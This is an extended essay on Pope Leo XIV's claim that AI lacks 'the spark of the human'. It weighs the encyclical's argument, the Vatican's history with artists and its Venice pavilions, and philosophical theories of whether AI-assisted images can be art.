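In English, Leo says that algorithms "lack the spark of the human, whereas" authentic culture and art preserve it, and he cites paragraph 122 of the encyclical. A listener could easily conclude that the encyclical draws this contrast, but only the part about culture and art comes from it. The distinction is clearer in Italian, where the remark about algorithms is a separate sentence before the quotation. The pope also posted the claim on X that day, and Scribner (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"*, quotes the post with that slightly grander phrase.

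Leo's step from May to October is defensible. If the spark comes from living with limits, and AI systems do not live, it makes sense to say that they lack it. He has in effect combined paragraph 122 with paragraph 99. But the October phrase, "the spark of the human", is vaguer. It could mean almost anything that people have and machines don't, whereas in May the spark meant a sense of fraternity and of injustice.

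### A gloss that went further than the encyclical

Nayyar's subheading, about a perspective "necessary to create art", conflates the two texts. In paragraph 99, Leo writes of the perspective "through which human beings grow in wisdom" and makes no claim about who or what can make art.

A link in the article may explain the mix-up. The words "Pope Leo XIV's earlier encyclical" link to Lee's report, which is mainly about the October speech. By 28 October the pope had said something close to what the line attributes to him, but he said it to a room of artists, not in the encyclical.

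The triennial's organisers kept closer to the text. In the Vatican's presentation of the series, Cardinal Tolentino credits the pope with the contrast between real and simulated compassion, but does not cite him as saying that a machine cannot make art.

### The argument in steps

Leo has never set out his case formally. Put together from the encyclical and the October speech, it runs roughly as follows:

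1. People live with limits: they are vulnerable, they suffer and they fail (paragraph 122).
2. By living with limits, they become able to sense a fraternity with others and to see injustice as a scandal. This is the spark (paragraph 122).
3. Nothing can have the spark without living in this way (unstated).
4. AI systems have no body and no experiences, and they do not understand what they produce (paragraph 99).
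5. So AI systems lack the spark (October speech).
6. Authentic art preserves the spark (paragraph 122, quoted in October).
7. What a machine generates cannot preserve a spark that the machine lacks (unstated).
8. Therefore machine output is not authentic art, and the difference lies in what it is and not merely in how it looks (October speech).

The conclusion follows if all the premises hold, but the argument depends on two that Leo doesn't state. Step 3 rules out any other way to gain a moral sense, and philosophers have long disputed whether art needs a maker who has lived and felt.

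Step 7 is weaker than it looks. A postcard of *Guernica* still conveys Picasso's protest, although the printing press felt nothing. The "millions of images created by others" also came from people who had the spark, so Leo needs to explain why none of it survives in what the model produces. He could reasonably reply, though he does not, that a postcard conveys one man's protest, while a model blends so many that nobody's is left. That reply works less well when a person with something to protest about directs the model and discards every image that doesn't express it.

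The argument also proves something slightly different from what Leo concluded. Its premises are about authentic art, but in October he distinguished machines from art in general. By the standard of paragraph 122, a cynical advertisement or a film that glamorises cruelty would fall into the same category as a machine's output, even if people made every frame. To separate all human art from machine output, Leo would have to say that all human art has the spark, and the word "authentic" suggests he does not believe that.

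### Which claims depend on which

Leo makes different kinds of claims, so a reader can accept some and reject others. He describes art as something that inquires, opens up possibilities and preserves a moral sense. This is partly a definition and partly a judgement about what matters, so no experiment could show whether it is right. Someone who thinks that art is whatever moves an audience will disagree with it.

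Leo's account of AI is closer to a factual claim, so later evidence could count against it. His statement that AI has no body is the easiest to check and may be the first to become outdated, since engineers already use AI models to control robots. Leo would presumably answer that a robot's body does not get tired or die as a human one does. It is much harder to establish whether a model experiences or understands anything.

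Leo says that AI puts creative industries at risk, that easy results can weaken creativity, and that algorithms tend to repeat what works. These effects on culture are a matter for economists and psychologists to assess. He words all of them as risks or tendencies, so a single illustrator's success or unemployment would not settle whether he is right.

Whether AI images are art matters less to what should be done than the October headlines imply. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has the same grievance whether or not its pictures count as art. Labels on AI images are useful both to buyers who admire them and to buyers who despise them. Even a real difference between human art and AI images would not save anyone's job if customers only want a cheap picture for a leaflet.

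In January, Leo called for protecting creators' ownership of their work. In paragraph 108 of the encyclical, he writes that data is the product of many contributors and that people should find ways to manage it as a common or shared good. He doesn't say whether a painting in a training set is the painter's property or part of that shared good, a question artists and AI companies are likely to care about.

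The rest of Leo's advice is moderate. He asks for legal frameworks and independent oversight in paragraph 106, and warns against demonising or idolising technological tools in paragraph 137. In paragraph 140, he says education about AI should include learning when not to use it. In October he offered artists and cultural institutions an alliance "for safeguarding what is human", but he proposed no test for telling human art from machine products and no rule for artists who use both.

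### How much authority the texts carry

An encyclical is one of the most authoritative forms of ordinary papal teaching, in which the pope does not infallibly define a dogma. In *Lumen gentium*, its 1964 constitution on the Church, the Second Vatican Council asked Catholics to give such teaching a religious submission of mind and will, which is more than polite attention but less than the assent of faith they owe to dogma. The council also said that Catholics can judge how much weight the pope intends a teaching to have by the kind of document, how often he repeats the point and how he expresses it.

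*Magnifica humanitas* belongs to the Church's social teaching, a tradition that Leo XIII began in 1891 with *Rerum novarum*, his encyclical on labour and industrial society. Leo XIV signed his own letter on its 135th anniversary, according to the bishops' conference of England and Wales (CBCEW's *Magnifica humanitas*). The dignity of every person is a settled principle of that tradition, unlike a description of how current software works. Leo XIV makes this distinction himself when he says in paragraph 97 that he is not offering a comprehensive treatment of AI, and warns in the next paragraph that statements about it date quickly. A Catholic who came to think that some future system understood what it wrote would be disputing a factual judgement on which the pope had already urged caution.

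The January message is a formal text for the whole Church, but it has less authority than an encyclical. A speech to invited artists has even less, and a post on X has hardly any. So Leo made his strongest claim about art in one of his weaker forms of teaching. The encyclical's authority covers the sentence about authentic art, which he quotes from paragraph 122, but not the words about algorithms beside it. If he repeats the ontological claim in weightier documents, Catholics will have more reason to treat it as settled teaching. For now, a Catholic painter can take the warning seriously, disagree with the ontological claim and keep using an image generator without disobeying anything in these passages.

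## How does the series fit the Church's record with artists and with AI?

In October, Leo told artists that the Church needs them, repeating an appeal that Paul VI made in 1964 and that every long-reigning pope since has renewed. Since 2013 the Vatican has also acted on this appeal by exhibiting contemporary art in Venice and Rome, and the triennial continues that work.

### Paul VI's apology

On 7 May 1964 Paul VI said Mass for a group of artists in the Sistine Chapel. In his homily, *«Messa degli artisti» nella Cappella Sistina* (1964), he gave a practical reason for wanting their friendship. A pope has to make the invisible world of God accessible and even moving, he said, and artists are the masters at this. They can put the spiritual world into words, colours and forms without stripping it of mystery. He said that without their help his ministry would become stammering and uncertain.

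He called this gift *Einfühlung*, a German word he explained as the ability to sense through feeling what thought alone cannot grasp. Theodor Lipps used the same word, and the English "empathy" began as a translation of it. The triennial's theme therefore has a papal precedent, although Paul VI meant approaching God through feeling, while Tolentino and Crespo mostly mean feeling with one another.

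Paul VI then complained that artists had gone off "to drink at other fountains", and that some of their work wounded the Church as guardian of humanity and of "the complete definition of man". He told them that others spoke a language of Babel that nobody understood, often not even the artists themselves. Leo now makes much the same complaint about AI systems.

In the best-known part of the homily, Paul VI then apologised to artists. He said the Church had made imitation the first rule for people who were creators. It had handed them a style, a tradition and a list of masters, and allowed them no alternative. "We have sometimes put a cloak of lead on you," he admitted, "forgive us!" The Church had also failed to explain the mysteries it wanted them to depict. Worse, it had resorted to substitutes, cheap works of little merit such as oleographs, which are mass-produced colour prints that imitate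 oil paintings.

He also set terms for the renewed friendship. Artists would express themselves freely, but they would take their themes from the Church and need religious instruction, because nobody may invent a religion. These conditions applied to art made for worship, which most of the triennial's works are not. He said the Council's recent constitution on the liturgy was the Church's half of the pact, which the artists had yet to sign.

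His tone was warmer the following year. In *Address of Pope Paul VI to Artists* (1965), a message for the close of the Second Vatican Council, he recalled that artists had built and decorated churches and made "the invisible world palpable". He offered them the Church's friendship on one condition: "if you are friends of genuine art, you are our friends."

### From John Paul II to Francis

The 1964 meeting helped produce the Vatican Museums' collection of modern and contemporary art. The museums inaugurated it in 1973 with a concert conducted by Leonard Bernstein, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune.

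John Paul II, who had been an actor and playwright before he became a priest, wrote his Letter to Artists in 1999. Sacred Architecture's *Meeting with Artists* reprints a speech in which Benedict XVI recalled that it was the first letter from a pope to artists. The letter distinguishes God, the creator who makes things from nothing, from the human artist, a craftsman who gives form and meaning to something that already exists. This complicates Leo's later objection to images calculated from other people's images. If all human art starts from existing material, using such material cannot be what disqualifies a machine. Leo would have to argue instead that a machine does not give the material meaning.

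John Paul II argued that the Church needs art. He also thought that art needs the Church, because religion had given artists so many of their subjects.

Benedict met about 250 artists of various countries and religions in the Sistine Chapel in November 2009 to mark the letter's tenth anniversary. Zenit's *Pope Gathers Artists* reports that he called them "custodians of beauty" and told them that the world needs authentic beauty. Paul VI used "genuine art", Benedict "authentic beauty" and Leo "authentic culture and art" to distinguish better human work from worse. Popes were making this distinction long before they could apply it to work made by machines.

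Francis was the most relaxed of them about confrontation. In *Pope Francis' address to artists* (2023), given in the same chapel for the modern collection's fiftieth anniversary, he called the Church's friendship with artists natural, because artists take seriously the richness of human life, including its contradictions and tragedies. He compared them to biblical prophets who confront uncomfortable things. His 200 guests included Andres Serrano, whose 1987 photograph "Piss Christ" shows a crucifix submerged in urine. When Serrano asked for a blessing, the pope playfully slapped his wrist and gave him a thumbs up.

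In February 2025, Tolentino read out Pope Francis's homily at the Jubilee of Artists. In *Holy Mass for the Jubilee of Artists 2025*, Francis asks artists to be witnesses to the "revolutionary vision" of the Beatitudes, the sayings in which Jesus blesses the poor, the hungry and those who weep. The triennial's attention to migrants, prisoners and mourners follows readily from that vision.

### The pavilions in Venice

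The Holy See first took part in the Venice Biennale in 2013 (Harris, 2026, *FKA Twigs and Brian Eno among artists included*). It returned in 2015 and then skipped several editions of the art exhibition. Under Tolentino it has taken part regularly, and 2026 was its fourth year in a row, counting the architecture exhibitions that alternate with the art ones.

For the 2024 art exhibition, the Vatican put its pavilion inside the women's prison on the island of Giudecca. Visitors handed in their phones, and inmates showed them round. Maurizio Cattelan covered the front of the prison chapel with an image of two enormous dirty feet. Claire Tabouret painted portraits from photographs that inmates gave her, and Simone Fattal put inmates' writing on slabs of lava. Two of the pavilion's artists, Corita Kent and Sónia Gomes, are also in the triennial.

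Francis was the first pope to visit. Leo praised the project in his October speech, saying that its purpose was to let the prisoners convey something about art and about themselves, not to bring art into a prison (Kathpress' *Papst dankt Biennale-Künstlern* gives the passage in German). This is a stronger form of the "school of empathy" than most of the triennial can offer, because the prisoners on Giudecca could respond to visitors, while visitors in Boston had to imagine the condemned people whose meals they saw on a screen.

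The 2026 pavilion, "The Ear Is the Eye of the Soul", closed on 22 November. It honoured Hildegard of Bingen, the twelfth-century abbess and composer, and consisted mainly of sound. The Dicastery for Culture and Education said in a press release that it had commissioned new works from 24 artists in response to a call to slow down. The call came from Koyo Kouoh, the Biennale's artistic director.

Visitors walked through a Carmelite monastery garden of 5,000 square metres, listening on headphones for about forty minutes. Kleyboldt's *Vatikan überrascht bei der Biennale in Venedig* describes the scent of lavender, Gregorian chant and a long poem to Mary in Patti Smith's voice. At the herb bed, Father Ermanno Barucco, who runs the garden, whispered the names of the plants. The artists had told him to speak more slowly and softly, as in prayer. Across the city, in a flood-damaged former church,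 the German film-maker Alexander Kluge, who died in March before the opening, had filled screens with Hildegard's images and modern texts.

One idea behind the pavilion does not fit easily with the case for human art. Ben Vickers, who curated it with Hans Ulrich Obrist, says in Plaza Lazo's *Music Becomes a Bridge Between Body and World* that Hildegard regarded her visions as gifts from God, for her to transmit. Tolentino values a work because it carries somebody's inner life, but Hildegard claimed that the important part of hers came from God. A theologian could reply that only a living person can receive such a gift, but then the maker's own feelings no longer fully explain the work's value.

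In 2025 the Dicastery also opened a permanent venue in Rome, Conciliazione 5, a contemporary art space on the road to St Peter's. Harris describes its programme so far as mostly painters, with George Rouy to be followed by Yan Pei-Ming and Vivian Suter.

### Why the Vatican wants contemporary art

Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the Dicastery's culture section, explained the policy in an interview for *Explaining the Vatican’s engagement with contemporary art* (Adibuah, 2026). He said that contemporary artists "have their fingers on the pulse of humanity" and can alert the Church to profound realities, sometimes in a strange or difficult style. He wants them to know that the Church is interested in today's art as well as that of the past.

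His other reason, also unrelated to AI, is outreach. The Church can meet many younger people at the Biennale who have little to do with religion. He compared this to the Vatican's interest in sport, saying that more people spend a given Sunday on sport than on faith, and that Catholics can either lament this or try to speak to them.

Some Catholics doubt the effort is worthwhile. Studio Matters' *Infrequently Asked Questions*, an essay that seems to date from the planning of the first pavilion, asks what qualifies the art of international fairs as an "engine of evangelization". It also asks why "today's fashionable brands" should do better with the crowd at these events when the Church's magnificent older art has not stopped Christianity's decline in its homelands. The essay mocks the Vatican's shift from regarding modern art as a breakdown to calling it a language that the Church must learn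 to speak.

If Michelangelo's art has not kept people in church, as this objection holds, that is also a reason to try something else. But it is fair to ask for results. Kleyboldt met a Canadian visitor who called the garden her best experience of the Biennale, and an American who thought it could help with the spiritual healing everyone needs. Both were evidently moved, but neither spoke of coming closer to the Church, and Kleyboldt was writing for a Catholic news agency.

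Tighe answers that conversation has value even before anyone converts. Asked about Serrano in 2023, he said that people should presume the good faith of an artist who is trying to say something and may need "strong measures to waken us up". That justifies inviting artists like Serrano well enough, but a sceptical parishioner could still ask why the Church should pay for a pavilion.

Leo himself seems to expect more than conversation. On 10 October he received the directors of some of the world's largest museums. Harris (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV addresses international museum directors at the Vatican* that Tristram Hunt, who runs the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, came away with the message that art is "a means of proclaiming the Gospel through beauty". Hunt found this refreshingly confident. An artist without faith might reasonably ask whether the Church wants to listen to artists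 or use their work to spread the Gospel.

### Who defines the human?

Elisa Giuliano raises that question outside the Church's own press, in the art journal e-flux. Her November 2026 essay starts with Leo's October meeting and goes back to Paul VI, whose admission about imposed styles she finds striking. But in her reading, his 1964 homily invited art to renew the language of faith, not necessarily to challenge the conception of the human it was to represent, and the Church kept the role of guardian for itself.

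She connects this to a much older ambiguity. Jesus told Peter that he would build his Church on "this rock", and the popes base their authority on that sentence. Giuliano finds two main meanings in the rock. One is an act of faith, a relationship with something that nobody can guarantee, possess or produce alone. The other is the foundation of an institution that has outlived empires and built its continuity partly through forms of ownership. She argues that the Church has never decided between them, and that each generation inherits the question.

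Under the heading "Defining the Human", she then turns to Leo, the first Augustinian pope. Augustine's theology of grace challenged the idea that individuals are self-sufficient, and Leo chose his name to honour Leo XIII and his *Rerum novarum*. The pope therefore comes to AI already seeing human beings as dependent, limited and in need of protection from a new kind of industry.

Her two meanings of the rock suggest two kinds of alliance with artists. If the Church already has a definition of humanity, artists are there to illustrate it, and a work that contradicts it breaks the terms of the alliance. If humanity is more like a matter of faith, artists may discover something about people that the Church does not yet know. Paul VI's terms for religious art are closer to the first kind. The prison pavilion was closer to the second, since the Vatican could not be sure what the inmates would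 tell visitors.

Leo's "alliance for safeguarding what is human" could be either. It asks for no profession of faith and, unlike the 1964 version, no religious instruction, but it does ask artists to accept that what is human is already known and that machines threaten it. The Church acts as guardian of the definition of man in both cases, but Paul VI thought some artists endangered that definition, while Leo is recruiting artists to protect it.

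Tighe's interviews predate the essay, but they contain the closest thing to a Vatican reply. He says the Church has learned from artists since its beginning, and that they see the world in ways it must "take account of". That concession is real but vague. Inviting Serrano showed that the Vatican can tolerate provocation. A harder test would be hearing from an artist who considers the line between people and machines less important than Leo does. The Vatican may already have such artists on its list.

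### AI in the Vatican's own projects

Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, a married couple who make music and art with AI, took part in the 2026 pavilion, according to the official list of exhibitors in La Biennale di Venezia's *Holy See*. They are best known for "The Call", an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London built around choral AI models, as Ocula reports. They trained the models on recordings they made of community choirs across Britain. It is unclear whether their piece for the Carmelite garden also used AI.

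The curators knew about the pair's work with AI when they chose them. Vickers founded the Serpentine's department of arts technologies. Obrist told Plaza Lazo that the pair had a deep connection to Hildegard and that he had talked with them long before the cardinal's invitation. He said they treat AI models as both tools and artistic material, and that collaboration can be "between humans and machines". He was speaking partly about another Venice show he curated with them, but he said he also saw the Hildegard project as a system that will go on changing.

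Kluge is a second possible case. A photograph published by the Academy of Fine Arts Vienna shows a screen of AI art in his 2026 exhibition there. His Vatican installation in Venice combined old images with new ones, so AI may have produced some of them, but the Vienna photograph doesn't prove that it did.

The clearest example of AI art with official Catholic backing is "Interconnected Hearts", the Taiwanese show that Tolentino praised, which ran until February 2025. Its three artists used 3D scanning, virtual reality, machine learning and other AI technologies. The Dicastery for Evangelization, a different Vatican ministry, put it on the official cultural calendar of the 2025 Jubilee, the National Catholic Register (2024) reported. We shouldn't make too much of this backing, because the Holy See is the only government in Europe that recognises Taiwan, and a cardinal at an embassy opening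 is unlikely to say that he disliked the show. However, the Dicastery did not have to add the show to its calendar.

The Vatican also uses AI on St Peter's Basilica. In November 2024 the office that maintains the basilica presented a digital model of it, made with Microsoft and the French company Iconem from about 400,000 photographs. AI software helped assemble the model and find cracks and missing pieces of mosaic. People who cannot travel to Rome can explore the basilica online. Leo has also engaged with the AI industry. In May 2026 he launched a commission on AI, days before releasing his encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, according to Fortune.

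None of this shows hostility to AI, and most of it is consistent with what Leo has said. The encyclical welcomes AI as a tool, and the line he drew in October rules out neither a survey of cracked mosaics nor the work of three Taiwanese artists who put their own names to it. The Vatican can show art made with AI without contradicting the pope's ontological difference, as long as AI is the tool and a person is the maker.

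Herndon and Dryhurst fit that distinction less neatly. They decide whom to record, how to train the model and what to play to the public, so they are makers by any ordinary standard. But the model produces singing that no choir sang, and Obrist calls the relationship a collaboration, a word people don't normally use for a tool. Leo was speaking in October to a group drawn partly from the Vatican's pavilions. The ministry that arranged the meeting had commissioned a work from Herndon and Dryhurst, but it has published no account of where their kind of work falls.

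Canta (2026), in *The Catholic case against A.I. art*, grants that generated pictures may be useful to parishes and publications on a budget, but argues that something is lost when they replace human creativity. Paul VI made nearly the same excuse for the oleographs, cheap substitutes the Church had bought partly because it could not afford anything better. He still apologised to artists and said that the worship of God had been badly served. A parish that generates its Christmas poster is doing what Paul VI apologised for, which is going without an artist, though it is not confusing a tool with a maker.

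## Does art need a maker who has lived and felt?

Leo's October claim could mean only that an AI system left to itself makes no art, or also that nothing people make with AI is art. The Vatican's own commissions suggest that it holds only the first view, but Leo did not say which he meant.

One picture can test both. It shows a kitchen table laid for two in evening light, with one chair empty. Suppose there are three versions that nobody can tell apart in identical frames. A widower painted the first from memory. An office worker who needed an illustration for a leaflet on bereavement made the second by typing a one-line prompt and taking the first result. A widow who cannot draw made the third. She spent six months with an image generator, threw away thousands of attempts and edited the last one until the table matched her memory.

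The painting, the leaflet picture and the widow's picture look the same, so they can differ only in how they came about or in what people do with them. Leo called this kind of difference ontological.

### Feeling passed from maker to viewer

Leo Tolstoy believed that art needs a maker who has felt something. In a definition quoted by The Marginalian (2013), he says that the artist consciously uses outward signs to pass on "feelings he has lived through", and that other people come to feel them too. He gives the example of a boy who tells others about meeting a wolf. The story is art if the boy feels the fear again as he tells it and his listeners feel it too. He need not have met a wolf, as long as he has often been afraid of one. A language model can draw on plenty of wolf stories, but on this theory it lacks the fear that would make its own story art.

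The painting and the widow's picture therefore count as art if viewers catch the grief. The leaflet picture may make people cry, but nobody was using it to pass on a feeling, unless the office worker was also grieving and chose it as one might choose a condolence card. Viewers can't tell, so a reader of the leaflet could feel united with a maker who doesn't exist. Tolstoy called this sense of unity infectiousness and thought it reliably separates real art from counterfeit, but it can't do so in this example.

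The theory also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to support the pope, because Tolstoy classed Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, one of Leo's three examples of authentic art, as bad art.

In 1938, the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood offered a subtler theory, in which the artist starts with a confused feeling and finds out what it is by making the work. Warburton (2025) explains that Collingwood contrasted this "art proper" with entertainment art, which sets out to produce a particular feeling in an audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood’s Aesthetics*, the artist and spectators jointly come to know a state of mind.

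Collingwood's theory favors the widow, because she learned something about what she was looking for from each image she rejected. A widower who had spent twenty years selling tourists the same sad picture of a kitchen would fare worse. The office worker knew from the start which feeling the leaflet needed, so that picture is entertainment art at best. The theory also fits Leo XIV's statement in the October speech that authentic art shares the restlessness Augustine found in the human heart.

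The usual objection is that much art has no obvious connection with emotion. *Feeling, Emotion, and Imagination*, a defence of Collingwood, concedes that this seems to refute his theory, but replies that he probably meant something broader than anger, fear or love. The theory would then include abstract textiles like those in the Boston show. It would also be harder to use as a test, because "emotion" would mean almost anything a maker is trying to clarify.

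### Choices that somebody answers for

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) bases his argument on the work of making art rather than on feeling. He describes art as the result of many choices. The writer of a ten-thousand-word story makes roughly ten thousand, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The model has to fill in the rest, either by taking something like an average of other people's choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Chiang adds that small choices matter as much as large ones, so an artist can't supply only the idea and leave the execution to a machine.

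This rules out the leaflet picture, but Chiang's argument allows the widow's. He discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for a gallery show. Chiang thinks that a person with such fine control over a generator could deserve to be called an artist. He doubts that companies want to sell a tool that demands months of work, but that is a prediction about products. His title is stronger than his argument. In a later interview for Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he compared AI's potential in creative writing to scanography, which is still a form of art, though a niche one, made with digital scanners.

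Chiang's critics mostly attacked the title. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied that AI art is real but not revolutionary. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry at the time, but thought the reason was still unknown and didn't see it as a limit built into the technology. Oliver's caution was sensible, because blandness depends on the model and the next one may be less bland.

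Counting choices gives strange results as a test of art, because a long tax return requires hundreds of them and some conceptual art requires very few. Chiang makes a better argument near the end of his essay, where he points out that "I'm sorry" means something if the speaker is sincere, even though it is one of the least original things anyone can say. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you" without being happy to see anyone.

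This supports Leo's conclusion but not his complaint that machines draw on other people's images. People also apologise in words they learned from others, and the problem with a machine's apology is that nobody is sorry.

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that a work belongs to a person if that person's reasons shape how it develops, however many of the steps a machine carries out. Someone who asks an AI system for a picture of a cat in boots chooses the subject, but the system's defaults supply the style. The user can then regenerate the picture fifty times and pick a favourite without leaving the range of pictures the system readily produces.

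Cao sets four conditions. The maker's reasons must be able to change in response to what appears. The maker must weigh those changes rather than just accept them. The new reasons must alter what happens next. And the maker must be able to reject the system's usual direction and start one that it did not suggest.

Suppose the generator keeps giving the widow a tasteful rustic table. After a month she realises that she misses the ugly plastic cloth, and she keeps correcting the system until it produces one. She then meets all four conditions, which Cao regards as necessary but not sufficient for authorship. If she had instead clicked through 5,000 rustic tables and kept the prettiest, her six months would have made her little more of an author than the office worker.

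### What an algorithm risks

The Vatican's own version of the case appeared before the October speech. Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and undersecretary of the Dicastery behind the triennial, published an essay on the encyclical and art in the July/August 2026 issue of Commonweal. He grants that a machine's screenplay could be faultless and moving, and might win an Oscar. But work generated by an algorithm, he writes, "answers to no one, risks nothing, loses nothing". He argues that art can be prophetic only because its maker has "an exposed body and a history".

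The philosopher Derek Matravers similarly argues in *There's no such thing as AI art* that a human artist, unlike an AI, has something at stake in every decision. He accepts that the maker may not matter to someone who wants only beauty from a picture.

*Guernica* is an awkward example of an artist taking a risk. Picasso was living in Paris when the bombs fell on the town in April 1937, and he painted the picture on commission for the Spanish Republic. He had personal ties and loyalty to Spain, but the people in physical danger were others. Artists also make plenty of good work without risking anything more than their time.

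The stronger half of Spadaro's argument is that artists answer for their work. Picasso made an accusation with *Guernica*. He could defend it or withdraw it, and other people could hold him to it. If a model had produced the same canvas from the words "war, cubist, grey", and nobody had meant anything by it, it might still disturb people, but it would not be an accusation. Leo's other two examples also depend on somebody meaning them.

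However, the risk and the responsibility fall on whoever puts a work before the public, whatever tool they used. A dissident who mocks a dictator with an image generator can go to prison. So this argument does not count against the widow's picture. Spadaro might still object to the picture, because he also thinks that removing the resistance of the medium abolishes creativity. But her thousands of failed attempts suggest that image generators offer some resistance too.

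### Duchamp's urinal and the art world

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an exhibition in New York as *Fountain*. Nobody had made it to express grief, and it looked like any other urinal. *Fountain* later became a standard example for institutional theories of art, which Arthur Danto and George Dickie pioneered in the 1960s and 1970s. On these theories, a thing becomes art through its place in an art world of artists, critics and enthusiasts.

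In the philosophy doctoral thesis *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, Vlaad (2026) recalls Dickie's example of paintings by chimpanzees, which are evidence about chimpanzees in a primatologist's study but can be art in a gallery. By the same reasoning, the leaflet picture becomes art if a gallery hangs it. The reasoning also implies that the widower's painting is not art while it stays in his attic, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson used this kind of case against Dickie and proposed that a work is art because of its relation to earlier art.

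Vlaad tests the theories on *The Electrician*, an image of two women that Boris Eldagsen generated with DALL-E 2. It won at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards, but Eldagsen refused the prize, saying he had wanted to see whether the competition could spot an AI image. It passes Dickie's test because he had presented it to an art world. It passes Levinson's because it descends from art that leaves something to chance, such as music John Cage composed with chance procedures. It clearly has four of the seven features on a checklist by Paul Ziff. One of the doubtful features is that an artist made it with skill and care.

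Vlaad also applies Dominic Lopes's theory that something is art if it belongs to one of the arts. By that theory, *The Electrician* qualifies as computer-generated art, meaning work that a program produces with little or no human interference.

Danto and Dickie agree with Leo that two things can look the same and differ in kind, but they disagree with him about the source of the difference. On their view, to count as art, a chimpanzee's painting needs people to present it. By the same reasoning, a picture that a model generates and nobody ever sees is not art. Only Lopes's theory might allow a machine to make art with no one involved, but, as Vlaad acknowledges, it leaves open what counts as one of the arts.

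Cross argues in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that if Duchamp's *Fountain* is art, then so is Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an AI image that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The leaflet picture is hard to defend as a readymade in this way, because Duchamp used his urinal to challenge the organisers to say why it wasn't art, whereas the office worker only filled a gap on a page. Eldagsen's entry and refusal were closer to Duchamp's gesture than his image was.

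Ted Nannicelli argued in 2025 that push-button AI images are not art at all. He likens them to Polaroid snaps, which people take to keep a memory, and compares the pleasure they give to the pleasure of looking at nature. Vlaad answers that Andy Warhol exhibited Polaroids and that even a casual user chooses a prompt and decides what to keep. Vlaad considers the result bad art, but still art. The office worker's leaflet picture would therefore be art for Vlaad but not for Nannicelli. The difference matters to Leo because bad art would be on the wrong side of his line.

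### The camera as a precedent

Photography met the same objection. Roger Scruton argued as late as 1981 that a photograph is the product of a causal process and therefore not art. Few people would now say this of Lisa Elmaleh's portraits in Boston or William Eggleston's pictures of the American South, even though a camera has no life experience or feelings. Chiang attributes the change to people gradually discovering how many choices a photographer makes. *AI as an Artistic Medium* (Helliwell, 2025) defends AI as a new medium in the same way that earlier writers defended photography and cinema.

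The comparison has limits. Cross points out that a photographer can know in principle what a lens filter will do, but nobody can know exactly what image a prompt will produce. Also, a photograph of a kitchen records a real kitchen and the leaflet picture doesn't, though a painting doesn't have to either.

A security camera takes pictures all night with nobody operating it, but people don't call those pictures art until someone finds an artistic use for the footage.

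### Creativity without a life behind it

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. Her definition does not mention suffering or a body, so a machine has a better chance of meeting it than of meeting Tolstoy's. It also barely distinguishes the three pictures, because all three use the same old device of the empty chair. Boden did not think such a test would settle whether a computer is really creative. She treated that question as partly a puzzle about meaning and partly a decision about how people should regard machines.

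Other philosophers have added conditions. Berys Gaut requires "flair", roughly skill and understanding as opposed to luck or mechanical search, and denies that AI has it. Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, argues that it can. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees. She accepts that following rules is compatible with creativity, since artists who work under strict rules can be creative. But those artists are agents, and in her view the rules of generative AI only model some functions of agency without producing an agent.

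This dispute matters less than it seems because creativity and art are different things. A chess move can be creative but isn't necessarily art, and a competent portrait can be art even if it surprises no one. If Helliwell is right, a model may be creative without having anything to denounce.

### Meaning without the maker's mind

Literary critics separated a work's meaning from its maker's thoughts long before image generators existed. In 1946 W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley wrote that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging literature. Roland Barthes announced "the death of the author", and Umberto Eco described the work of art as open, meaning that each reader completes it. Italo Calvino said in 1967 that writers were already writing machines and that a mechanical device could take his place.

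In *The question of AI authorship*, Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) suggest that machine-written texts may fit Eco's description even better than human ones, because readers have to supply the coherence themselves. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) likewise treats authorship as context that may alter a poem's meaning but that readers don't need in order to respond to it. On this view, a bereaved woman is not mistaken when she recognises her own kitchen in the leaflet.

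*Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (2025), a study of AI images of Bible stories, starts from a similar observation but comes closer to Leo's position. The researchers sometimes saw symbolic depth in the images but could locate it only in the observer, and they concluded that the missing intention is an essential difference from human art. The two sides agree that the viewer supplies the meaning in such a picture, but disagree about whether that is enough to make it art. One reason to doubt that it is enough is that people see faces in clouds without calling the clouds art.

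The critics were writing about how to interpret works that people had made, so their advice to ignore the maker doesn't show that art can do without one. Duman and colleagues say they do not want to deny the writer's part in crafting a text. T. S. Eliot, who called an artist's progress a continual "extinction of personality", added that only people who have personality and emotions know what it means to want to escape them. Even Vlaad, who thinks that AI-written texts have no author, concludes that readers give them meaning by imagining one.

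### Artists who use AI

Mario Klingemann, who often programs and trains his own models, has no doubt that he is the artist. *From Tools to Authors* (Arielli, 2024) quotes him asking whether, if you heard someone playing the piano, you would say, "Is the piano the artist?" He calls neural networks "my brushes that I learn to use".

Klingemann's installation *Memories of Passersby I* (2018) doesn't quite fit the comparison with a piano. A piano stops when the pianist goes home, but the installation uses a model he trained on thousands of old portraits to keep generating new faces automatically. A wind chime is a better comparison, since it plays tunes that nobody wrote and we still praise the person who built it. Klingemann can fairly claim the installation as his work, but it is harder to say that he made a particular face that appeared at night in an empty room.

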